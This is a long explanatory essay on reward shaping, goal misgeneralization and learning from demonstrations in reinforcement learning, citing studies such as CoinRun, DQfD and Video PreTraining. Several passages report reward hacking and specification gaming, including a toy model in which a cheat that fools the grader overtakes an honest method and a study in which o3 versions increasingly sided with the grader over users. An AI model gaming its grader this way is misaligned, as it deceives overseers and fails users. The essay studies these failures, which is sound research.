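Language models now write shaping rewards too, usually without the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for a version of the key-and-door task. One of the rewards included 0.02 for every step forward. The learner walked in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. With gamma at 0.99, even a learner that turns on every other move and never stops can collect a discounted total of about 1 from these steps.

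The average results were much better. On the eight-by-eight version of the task, learners succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with no extra reward, 58.3 per cent with rewards the model wrote in one try, and 97.6 per cent when the model could revise its rewards after short test runs. Hand-designed rewards reached 100 per cent. A bonus without a guarantee can evidently work very well, especially if the learner can collect it only once, such as a reward for first picking up the key. But on a small grid with lava, learners did best with no extra reward, succeeding 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent with the model's first attempt.

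The benefit of revising is also less certain than these averages suggest. The revising model was given a list of common mistakes that the one-try model was not. When Wang and colleagues gave both setups the same instructions and tested them with three language models on two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A language model's hints can instead be supplied through potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* that the model score how close the learner is to its current subgoal, and they use that score as the potential. They checked on a three-state task that even badly wrong potentials, up to 20 times the size of the task's reward, left the best policy unchanged. They switched the shaping off in their training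 runs because querying the model at every step was too slow, so it isn't known whether the scores speed up learning.

Their formula also needs a correction before the guarantee holds. It scores both the old state and the new one against the old subgoal, so when the subgoal changes, the potentials no longer cancel. If a learner finishes one subgoal with a score of 1 and starts the next with a score of 0, the formula never subtracts that drop from the reward, so the learner in effect receives an ordinary bonus for finishing subgoals. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

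### A different goal for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping is useful because it keeps the learner's goal the same as the designer's. There is also an argument for making them different. It comes partly from Barto himself, in Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

The score a designer uses to judge a learner can be separate from the reward the learner trains on. For a given learner and set of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads the learner to the highest average score. The designer's score is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can't do worse than it, and a different reward often does better.

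In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a learner moves around a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's score counts only meals, but the learner can't eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards. Every reward that outscored the best one based on meals alone also penalised thirst, although drinking itself adds nothing to the score.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards help by making up for the learner's limitations. In their clearest example, a learner hunts worms in three short dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the learner eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The learner can't see the worm until it reaches it and doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. It plans far ahead, but its model of the world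 doesn't include this information.

Sorg and colleagues rewarded a learner both for eating and for taking actions it had not recently taken in the same situation. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the less recent actions.

| Learner | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Trains on the designer's reward, 1 per worm | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
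| Trains on the best mixture | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's own reward, the learner did far worse than chance, presumably because it settled into a routine that never took it to the right corridor. Rewarding it for actions it had taken less recently kept it moving from one corridor to the next, which partly made up for its lack of memory. Learning the same policy faster would not have been enough, because this learner has to keep exploring throughout its lifetime. Potential-based shaping is meant to speed up learning, not to create a permanent habit that the task's reward doesn't support.

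### A reward that fits one learner

The obvious objection is that an optimal reward is, by definition, optimal for one learner in one set of environments. In the food-and-water grid, the best penalty for thirst was 0.04, and only penalties close to that beat the best reward based on meals alone. When the penalty was too large, the learner drank so often that it had too little time to eat. Singh and colleagues also suggest that the simplest reward for meals did badly because it was never negative, so Q-values that started near 0 couldn't be optimistic enough to encourage exploration. Different starting Q-values might therefore have produced some of the improvement that came from changing the reward.

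Finding the reward is also demanding, because the designer must already be able to measure the real score and must train the learner from scratch for each candidate. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper on learning such rewards, notes that exhaustive search does not scale to larger problems.

Sorg and colleagues found some evidence that the rewards can transfer. They built two more worm grids, one with a dark room where the learner loses track of its position and one with a strong fan. In both, the best reward discouraged the learner from entering places that its model predicted badly. In the grid with the fan, the learner got 0.0782 worms per step with the reward tuned for the dark room, nearly as many as the 0.0806 it got with the reward tuned for that grid, and far more than the 0.0335 it got with the designer's own reward. But the two grids were similar, and the learner was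 the same in both.

Transfer to a better learner is a harder test. In another version of the corridors, the learner could see the worm but plan only a limited number of moves ahead. Once it could plan eight moves ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the designer's reward was as good as any other. Sorg and colleagues expect that the advantage of a separate reward will generally shrink as learners become less limited.

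If the designer keeps the old reward anyway, it may become harmful. The worm corridors have 45 combinations of a square and an action. A learner that could cycle through them all evenly would earn about 0.97 per step for doing things it had not done recently. Eating worms at the highest rate in the table would add less than 0.02, so a learner good enough to maximise this reward would have little reason to eat them.

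The same problem could arise in their last experiment, which used a two-part arm hanging from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the elbow. The task is to swing the tip above a line at height 0.5 as quickly as possible. The best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 at each step, and it helped except when the learner's value function was at its coarsest. But the attempt ends when the tip crosses the line. A learner skilled enough to keep the tip just below the line would receive nearly 0.4 per step, and finishing the task would end that reward.

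## The case that any guidance can change the goal that is learned

Several policies can earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere. On one view, anything that guides training may therefore influence which of these policies the learner acquires, even if it leaves the reward unchanged. If so, what the learner ends up pursuing isn't determined by keeping hints out of the reward, as Sutton and Barto want, or by using potential-based shaping, which adds hints to the reward without changing which policies are best.

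### Reward as a reinforcer

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is better understood as something that changes a learner than as a description of what the learner will want. The argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which make actions more likely when they lead to more reward than usual. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever the robot was doing when it succeeded, such as spotting and grasping trash, but they need not make the robot care about the button.

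Turner argues that selecting policies that earn a lot of reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the learner earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then a policy that seeks reward, one that seeks the goal and one that seeks red objects all do equally well.

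Turner also expects that reward will rarely be a learner's main aim, but that prediction now looks less certain. OpenAI treats reward-seeking as one more wrong goal that training can produce. In July 2026, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tested versions of the o3 language model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions more often went with the grader's choice. But training still favoured one of several things that occur together, so the result doesn't weaken the more general argument.

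### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a learner on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Collecting the coin ends the attempt and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The learner saw only the pixels on the screen and had no memory. It trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

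The researchers then put the coin in random places. The learner still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that such a learner earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins only by accident.

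Langosco and colleagues let the learner pass through the end wall to see what it was heading for. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Its value function was wrong in a different way, giving the highest values to positions just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference.

The advice to put hints in the value function assumes that experience will correct them, and this case shows a limit to that advice. Experience could not correct the value function here because the learner had received all its rewards beside that wall.

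Placing coins randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the learner far less likely to miss the coin and run to the end. In the version by Shah and colleagues, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for learners to find coins anywhere.

### The difference from specification gaming

Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming in that the learner scores badly. The circling bicycle scored well, but the CoinRun learner earned nothing when it missed the coin. CoinRun's reward was already correct, so leaving the reward alone prevents the bicycle's failure but not CoinRun's.

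"Goal" here describes behaviour. An observer can predict what the learner will do by supposing that its goal is to get to the right. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally, but it does require the learner to remain capable of the intended task, so a learner that gets stuck or moves at random has failed in some other way.

Another game that Langosco and colleagues tested resembles the key-and-door grid. The learner collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests gave reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was most of the work. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the learner went out of its way to collect every key, including the half it didn't need, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures of its own keys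 in the corner of the screen. A bonus for picking up keys could easily have caused this behaviour, but the learner came to pursue keys for their own sake with only the task's own reward.

Choices that seem unrelated to the goal can also affect which goal is learned. In another grid world, Shah and colleagues' learner gained 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields gave no reward, but each could destroy one monster. Learners that trained in attempts of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. When these learners were run for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Learners that trained in attempts of 100 steps did not keep favoring shields in this way. Shortening attempts to speed up training could therefore change what the learner pursues, just as supplying a demonstrator may produce a learner that follows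 bad demonstrators as well as good ones.

### Why the likelier of two equal actions gains

In July 2026, Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, published a toy model of how a starting policy can decide between equally rewarded options. The learner chooses among three actions. It keeps a number θ for each and turns these numbers into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p₁ = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂ + e^θ₃)

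and likewise for p₂ and p₃. If the actions give rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the average reward is

r̄ = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃

A policy-gradient algorithm changes each θ in proportion to how much a slight increase in it would raise the average reward. A slight increase in θ₁ raises p₁ at the rate p₁(1 − p₁), and lowers p₂ and p₃ at the rates p₁p₂ and p₁p₃. The effect on the average reward is therefore

p₁(1 − p₁)r₁ − p₁p₂r₂ − p₁p₃r₃ = p₁(r₁ − r̄)

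The push on an action is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The probability matters because the learner gets more evidence about actions it takes more often.

Now let actions 1 and 2 both give a reward of 1, and let action 3 give 0. The ratio p₁/p₂ equals e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so it depends only on the difference between θ₁ and θ₂. That difference changes at the rate

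p₁(1 − r̄) − p₂(1 − r̄) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − r̄)

The average reward stays below 1 as long as action 3 has any chance of being chosen. So if action 1 starts out more likely than action 2, the ratio of action 1's probability to action 2's keeps rising.

For example, suppose the learner starts with probabilities of 20, 10 and 70 per cent. Training then takes it through these points:

| Action 1 (reward 1) | Action 2 (reward 1) | Action 3 (reward 0) | Ratio of action 1 to action 2 |
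|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 |
| 60% | 17% | 23% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 13% | 7% | 6 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 11 |

The path follows from the fact that the sum of the three θ's and the difference between e^(−θ₂) and e^(−θ₁) both stay constant in this model. Action 2 becomes more likely at first and then less likely, although it earns the full reward every time. With enough training, the learner almost always chooses action 1.

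The same mathematics applies if the options are whole policies, such as "go to the coin" and "go right", or different reasons for doing the same thing. In one of Geodesic's simulations, an "aligned" and a "misaligned" way of thinking produce identical actions in training and different actions elsewhere. Simulated runs that start with different mixtures of the two have indistinguishable training results, and it is only possible to tell which way of thinking took over by testing them in new situations.

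Real algorithms estimate these pushes from a limited number of attempts, so luck also matters. When two good actions start exactly equal, the learner tends to settle on whichever it happens to try more at the beginning. Larger batches of attempts and smaller updates reduce the effect of luck.

Whether the lead grows also depends on the algorithm. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave the first proof that the ratio keeps rising. They also point out that the ratio would stay at 2 to 1 under a different update rule, the natural gradient. An initial lead would still survive, because nothing in the reward counteracts it.

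### A cheat that earns more

Geodesic also considered a case in which three options earn different rewards. An honest method succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, so its average reward is 0.8. A cheat fools the grader every time and earns 1. The third option fails and earns 0.

Suppose the learner starts out using the honest method 9 per cent of the time, cheating 1 per cent of the time and failing otherwise. The average reward is 0.082. The push on the honest method is 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082), or about 0.065, and the push on the cheat is 0.01 × (1 − 0.082), or about 0.009. The honest method grows much faster, even though the cheat earns more.

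This lasts only while failure keeps the average low. If the learner reaches the point where it uses the honest method in 99 per cent of attempts and the cheat in 1 per cent, the average reward is 0.802. The honest method now earns slightly less than average, so training makes it less likely and the cheat more likely. If every θ moves by exactly its push at each update, the cheat makes up more than half of all attempts after about 270 updates. If the cheat had started this stage ten times rarer, at 0.1 per cent, this would have taken about 2,500 updates, roughly nine times as many.

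Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in the idealised model, any option earning less than the best one eventually dies out, whatever the starting probabilities. Real training is finite and uses samples, so a learner may never try a rare enough cheat. But sampling also led some of Geodesic's simulated learners to find the cheat early by luck and adopt it, even though the exact calculation from the same starting points led to honesty over the same amount of training.

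The model suggests that a starting policy can determine which of several equally rewarded behaviours is learned, but that its influence doesn't last indefinitely when another behaviour earns more. This rule should be tested on real methods.

### Alice, Bob and the year 2027

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on language models they had trained to contain several policies at once. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. In half the answers, the model called itself Alice, answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. In the other half, it called itself Bob and did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

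They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers and none for using either name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on B questions, which differed only in their label, fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on B questions had the opposite effect, and with a 27-billion-parameter model the gap was wider, at 92 per cent against zero.

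Alice earned more reward than Bob because only Alice answered A questions. Training on this reward therefore selected Alice, including her refusals on B questions, because the fine-tuning had linked the two habits. The reward did not specify what to do with B questions, so the starting policy determined the behavior on them.

The names aren't essential. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Reinforcement learning on B questions, where the Chinese policy gave the right answers, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40 to 95 per cent and lowered the share of correct answers to A questions from 55 to 11 per cent. This happened despite a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for giving words different probabilities than the fine-tuned model does.

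An experiment with dates comes closer to testing both halves of the rule. Each question carried a year from 2024 to 2027, and the model learned three policies, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. These policies made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples.

| Stage | Most common policy | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Answers up to 2024 | 78% |
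| After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions | Answers up to 2025 | 81% |
| After further reinforcement learning on 2026 questions | Answers up to 2026 | 96% |

On 2025 questions, the second and third policies earn the same reward, and the model learned the one that was more common in the fine-tuning examples. On 2026 questions, only the third policy earns any reward, and the model learned it despite its poor start. None of the three policies answered 2027 questions, so accuracy on those stayed at zero throughout, even with repeated training on recent questions.

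These models were built to behave like the theory, and evidence from more ordinary training fits it less closely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares a language model's answers to chess puzzles before and after reinforcement learning. On easier puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes strengthened a wrong first choice, but it also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never played before.

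A better starting policy can also make cheating less of a problem. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from one starting policy improved a model's performance on its training tasks but made it worse on others, mainly because it learned to stop early. When the starting policy was trained on more diverse examples and everything else stayed the same, performance on the other tasks improved. The paper suggests that a model that can already do the tasks has less need of shortcuts. This fits the toy model's prediction of a delay, but it doesn't show whether the shortcuts would return with more training.

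### How much this proves

Geodesic Research cautions that the toy model does not prove anything about language models. The model has three actions and one task, and its exact results depend on the softmax. Geodesic also says in its research agenda that the field has not yet seriously tested how far a good starting policy can resist later reinforcement learning. Most examples of goal misgeneralization have a similar weakness, because researchers designed them to produce the failure. They show that it can happen but not how often.

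A second reply is that more varied training can remove the ambiguity, as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, so the designer should improve the training levels and needn't worry much about the guidance. This is probably right when the designer knows which features to vary, but a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a learner to find cheese in a maze, varying the cheese's position within a region near the top right corner. The learner kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

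Shah and colleagues add that designers can't anticipate everything that will change after training. Variety could also encourage a different wrong goal. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, gives a reason why training in many environments might favour habits useful in all of them, such as seeking reward. But some curricula reduce goal misgeneralization, so how the variety is introduced may matter too.

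These problems are not a reason to put hints in the reward instead. Suppose the designer of CoinRun added a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the coin. With every coin at the right-hand end, getting closer to the coin would be almost the same as moving right, so the bonus would leave the same ambiguity and might even teach the learner to run right sooner. A shaped reward can distinguish the two goals only in levels where they differ, and the coin's own reward already distinguishes them there.

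### Separating guidance from the training levels

Most guidance, such as a demonstration, changes both the learner's policy and the situations the learner then encounters. Experiments in CoinRun show that the situations alone can change the goal that is learned. An experiment would have to vary the two separately to tell which one changed the goal.

In CoinRun, for instance, all learners could have the same reward and the same amount of reinforcement learning. Before that training, one group would copy a player who went to the coin wherever it was, another would copy a player who always ran right, and a third would get no guidance. Both players would record their demonstrations on the same levels, with coins in random places. Each group would then be split among sets of training levels in which none, 2 per cent or half of the coins were away from the end. The test would use new levels with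 the coin moved, and would compare learners that had earned equal reward in training. If the guided groups differed when the coin never moved in training but not when it often did, then guidance would be affecting the learned goal only when the training levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from running right.

Even on identical levels, learners with different starting policies would visit different places. A stricter version would record everything a guided learner experienced and train an unguided learner on that record. This requires an algorithm that can learn from another learner's experience, such as Q-learning. Any remaining difference would be due to the guidance itself, not the situations it led to.

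In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) came close to the simpler version. They trained 12 learners to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each on a second object, which gave 96 more learners with various training histories. Finally, they offered every learner a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

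Learners still favoured features of their first object after training on a second one that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the learner came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned to value the second object's new feature less than it otherwise would have. In such cases, reversing the order of the two training stages could significantly change the learner's final preferences. But the first stage rewarded a different object, so it taught a different task. A hint about how to do the same task might have a weaker lasting effect, or none.

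## Demonstrations: do they only speed learning up, or decide what is learned?

A learner can copy a demonstration once, before reinforcement learning begins, or keep being trained to imitate it throughout. In the first case, the learner can still use the task's reward to unlearn the demonstrator's mistakes, provided they reduce its reward during training. Continued pressure to imitate can change which policy is best, much as a badly designed bonus can.

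### How a demonstration enters training

A recorded demonstration is a list of states with the action the demonstrator took in each. In behavioural cloning, the learner trains on this list by supervised learning, before it receives any reward. For each state, training reduces

cloning loss = −log(probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action)

A policy that picks at random among four moves has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives the demonstrator's move a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Reinforcement learning then starts from the cloned policy, and the designer no longer needs the recordings.

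A designer can also keep the recordings in the replay memory, the store of past moves on which many learners train repeatedly. The learner can then work backwards from the demonstrator's successes before it has any of its own.

Another method adds the cloning loss to the loss for reinforcement learning:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × cloning loss

If the designer shrinks the weight λ towards 0 during training, the learner copies at first and later follows the reward alone. (Designers also use recordings just as places to start attempts from, which is a kind of curriculum.)

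### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined copying with the replay memory. Their algorithm, DQfD, first trains on the recordings alone, then on a mixture of recordings and its own experience, and it never deletes the recordings. Its loss for a recorded move has four parts:

loss = one-step error + ten-step error + margin term + weight penalty

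The one-step error is the usual Q-learning error, squared. The ten-step error adds up ten rewards before it relies on a Q-value, so value spreads back along the demonstration faster. The weight penalty discourages overfitting to a few recordings. The margin term does the copying:

margin term = highest value, over all actions a, of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, demonstrator's action)

Here l(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the demonstrator went left, and the learner's Q-values are 0.5 for left, 0.6 for right and less for the rest. Adding the margin raises the value for right to 1.4, so the term is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. It falls to 0 only when the Q-value for left is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

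Without the margin term, nothing would constrain the Q-values of actions the demonstrator avoided, because the recordings contain no examples of them. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state, so it would spread these arbitrary values to every earlier state. When Hester and colleagues removed the term, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) was tested on 42 Atari games, using demonstrations from a person who had played each one between three and twelve times. In the first million steps, it outscored a similar learner without demonstrations on 41 games. The other learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. On some games, the demonstrations did more than speed up learning. No earlier learner had scored above zero in *Pitfall*, where rewards are very rare and penalties common, but DQfD averaged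 50.8.

DQfD beat the player's best demonstration in 14 games, so the player's skill did not limit it. Cloning alone did worse than the player in every game. In *Road Runner*, learners typically find a scoring exploit that people don't use. DQfD was given only human demonstrations, yet it beat the player's best score and eventually matched the learner trained without demonstrations. It probably found the exploit too, so good demonstrations may not prevent specification gaming.

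The margin term applies throughout training, though. In the key-and-door grid with gamma at 0.9, the true value of the best move is at most 0.19 above that of stepping back, so a margin of 0.8 requires a larger gap than the task contains. The Q-learning errors push the estimates back towards the true values, and in the states the demonstrator visited, the learner settles on a compromise between those values and the margin. If the demonstrator chose badly there, the margin term continues to favour the bad choice.

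### When demonstrations become a reward

Some methods alter the reward by building one from demonstrations. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto suggest. Another, adversarial imitation, trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the network classifies as the demonstrator's.

*Rank-Then-Act* (2026) scores a learner's progress using only expert video. It describes the signal as reward-free because none of it comes from the task, and suggests that this reduces the risk of reward hacking. But the learner is still trained to raise a score, so it would be rewarded for anything that raises the score without real progress, as the bicycle learner was for riding in circles. *SRPO* (2025) needs no further demonstrations after a robot policy's initial supervised training. It rewards failed attempts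 according to how closely they resemble the learner's own successes, and the success rate rose from 48.9 to 99.2 per cent. This is a strong result for a progress reward, but it shows little about what demonstrations do when the reward is left unchanged.

### How copying errors add up

A cloned policy trains only on states the demonstrator visited, but once it acts for itself, its mistakes take it to other states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound as a result. A policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's states can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps, compared with Tε if it stayed in those states.

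Suppose a clone makes one mistake in every 1,000 actions while it stays on the demonstrator's path. If it always returns to the path at once, it makes 0.001 × T mistakes on average in T actions. If it never returns and every later action is wrong, the chance that action t is wrong is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. The last column gives the sum of these chances over all T actions.

| Length of task | Mistakes if it recovers at once | Mistakes if it never recovers |
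|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 actions | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 actions | 1 | 368 |

Without recovery, a task of 100 actions produces about ninety times as many mistakes as a task of ten.

One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states the clone actually reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes an algorithm for this called DAgger. The clone acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the clone trains again on everything collected so far. If the expert can recover from the clone's mistakes within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

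How much a learner's errors grow with the length of the task depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work in which a different loss removes the harmful effect of length when states and actions are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with length, even in a physically stable system.

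Reinforcement learning can repair these errors without further help from an expert. The learner reaches states through its own mistakes and learns how to recover from the rewards that follow. The clone only needs to succeed occasionally for this to work. On a route of twenty moves, a clone that is right nine times in ten and can't recover succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, while a learner that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes an example, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After training on a single demonstration, it succeeded 4 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for success raised this to 97 per cent.

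### Which part of the learner to prime

How much a demonstration helps also depends on which part of the learner the designer applies it to. In 1997, Schaal compared applying it to the policy, the value function, and the learner's model, which predicts what each action will do.

The main task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the learner had to pump it back and forth. With a policy primed from five demonstrations, the learner could pump at once, but learning to balance at the top took as long as it did from scratch. Priming the value function didn't help, because five demonstrations cover too few of the possible states. Priming the model didn't help by itself either. But when the learner also used the model to practise, with five simulated attempts after each real one, it needed only two or three real attempts to learn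 the task.

Schaal then had a robot arm balance a pole. The robot needed 10 to 20 attempts without a demonstration, but succeeded on its first attempt after watching a person balance the pole for 30 seconds and building a model from what it saw.

This complicates Sutton and Barto's advice to start with a good value function, since a few demonstrations may not be enough to produce one. The model also has an advantage that Schaal did not test. It predicts the results of actions without ranking them, so it doesn't tie the learner to the demonstrator's method. Its predictions can still be wrong in states the demonstrator never visited.

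### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used demonstrations on a far larger scale in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Their learner played *Minecraft*, a game of digging and building with blocks, using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Many people post videos of the game, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. So the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their keys, and trained a network to infer the keys from the images before and after each action. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to copy the labelled actions.

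The reinforcement learning task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Collecting even one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which random play will practically never produce.

Some runs included a KL penalty, which kept the learner close to a frozen copy of the cloned policy.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Result of reinforcement learning |
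|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Cloned from all the video | Yes | Reward near 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces, but couldn't smelt iron |
| Cloned again on videos of the early game | Yes | Reward of 25; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |
| Cloned again on videos of the early game | No | Stopped improving after 100,000 attempts, with nothing beyond a crafting table |

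People given the same task made the diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent. The best learner made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent.

Baker and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to forgetting. While the learner was being rewarded for chopping wood, it probably lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before it reached the stage where they earned reward. So training can erase even a correct starting policy too soon. The KL penalty slowed the forgetting. Its weight began at 0.2 and halved about every 1,400 rounds of training, so the learner was freer to depart from human play later.

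These results come from one run of each kind, and the run without the penalty also used a lower learning rate, the best of five that the researchers tried. The reward included points for intermediate items: an eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs, 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for each diamond pickaxe. Limits on the rewards for early items kept the learner from collecting planks forever. The experiment therefore can't show that demonstrations would work without progress rewards. Those rewards weren't enough on their own, though, because the learner with a random start received them too and learned almost nothing.

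### Robots with and without demonstrations

Robot experiments in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also suggest that a hard task may need demonstrations before reinforcement learning can make any progress. A general robot model that began reinforcement learning without first copying examples of the particular task almost never succeeded in simulation, even after several million steps, and never succeeded on the real robot.

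Demonstrations can also keep training stable after the start. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares learners on simulated robot tasks. With ordinary PPO, performance collapsed on about half of the tasks. A learner that used reinforcement learning and also kept copying from a memory that began with ten demonstrations succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Copying alone reached 70 per cent with ten demonstrations and 89 per cent with a hundred. The learner that did both also finished tasks in fewer steps than the policy that only copied, so in this case the continued copying didn't limit it to the demonstrators' pace.

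Suggested actions and recorded successes can help at different stages of learning. *SimLauncher* (2025) trained a real robot to pick up and place objects, with a policy from simulation suggesting actions. The robot struggled early on without the suggestions but then improved quickly. It did worst of all when its training data lacked recordings of successful attempts on the real robot, perhaps because its value function overfitted.

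In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaying demonstrations raised success at moving a bowl from 80 to 100 per cent, but each figure is based on ten attempts, so this comparison is less clear.

Two studies suggest that much of a robot's reliability comes from practice, though their robots learned by rewriting programs or notes, not by training a policy with reinforcement learning. In *ReSkill* (2026), robots given one demonstration reached their first success sooner on tasks with several stages. The demonstration had no consistent effect on the time needed to reach a version that succeeded in all eight test layouts, which was 4.5 hours with it and 4.2 without it on one task, and 2.1 hours with it and 3.2 without it on another. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent that only took notes on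 a demonstration succeeded 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent when it also practised.

### Held to the demonstrator's method

Suppose the demonstrator in the key-and-door grid takes twenty moves to reach the goal, and a ten-move route branches off at the start. With gamma at 0.9, the long route has a return of about 0.14 and the short one about 0.39. Let p be the probability that the learner takes the short route. If a cloning loss with weight λ stays in place, training maximises

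0.14 + 0.25p + λ × log(1 − p)

The last part is the penalty for departing from the demonstration at the branch. Setting the slope to zero gives 1 − p = λ/0.25. With λ at 0.01, the learner takes the short route 96 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1 it does so 60 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.25 or more it never does. More training doesn't make it take the short route more often, because the policy at each λ is already the best one for the combined loss.

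Starting from a cloned policy has no such permanent effect, but it can cause a long delay. In Geodesic's toy model, a learner that begins by taking the short route 1 per cent of the time needs a little over 200 updates to take it half the time, and one that begins at 0.1 per cent needs about 2,000.

Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, measured the effect of a lasting imitation loss when the demonstrations are poor. A simulated robot arm learned to reach a cube while avoiding a small obstacle, then had to relearn the task with a larger one. Each method started from the same policy and retrained six times.

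Some learners had a cloning loss of fixed weight. Others added a filter that ignores a recorded action whenever the learner's value function gives the learner's own action a higher value. The researchers' own method trains a separate policy to copy the recordings. The main learner uses that policy only to help estimate the value of the next state, so it isn't directly trained to match the recorded actions.

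| Demonstrations | Lasting imitation loss | With the filter | Separate copying policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an expert policy | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| One poor recording, repeated | 0% | 17% | 83–100% |
| By a person, reaching the cube | 33% | 50% | 100% |
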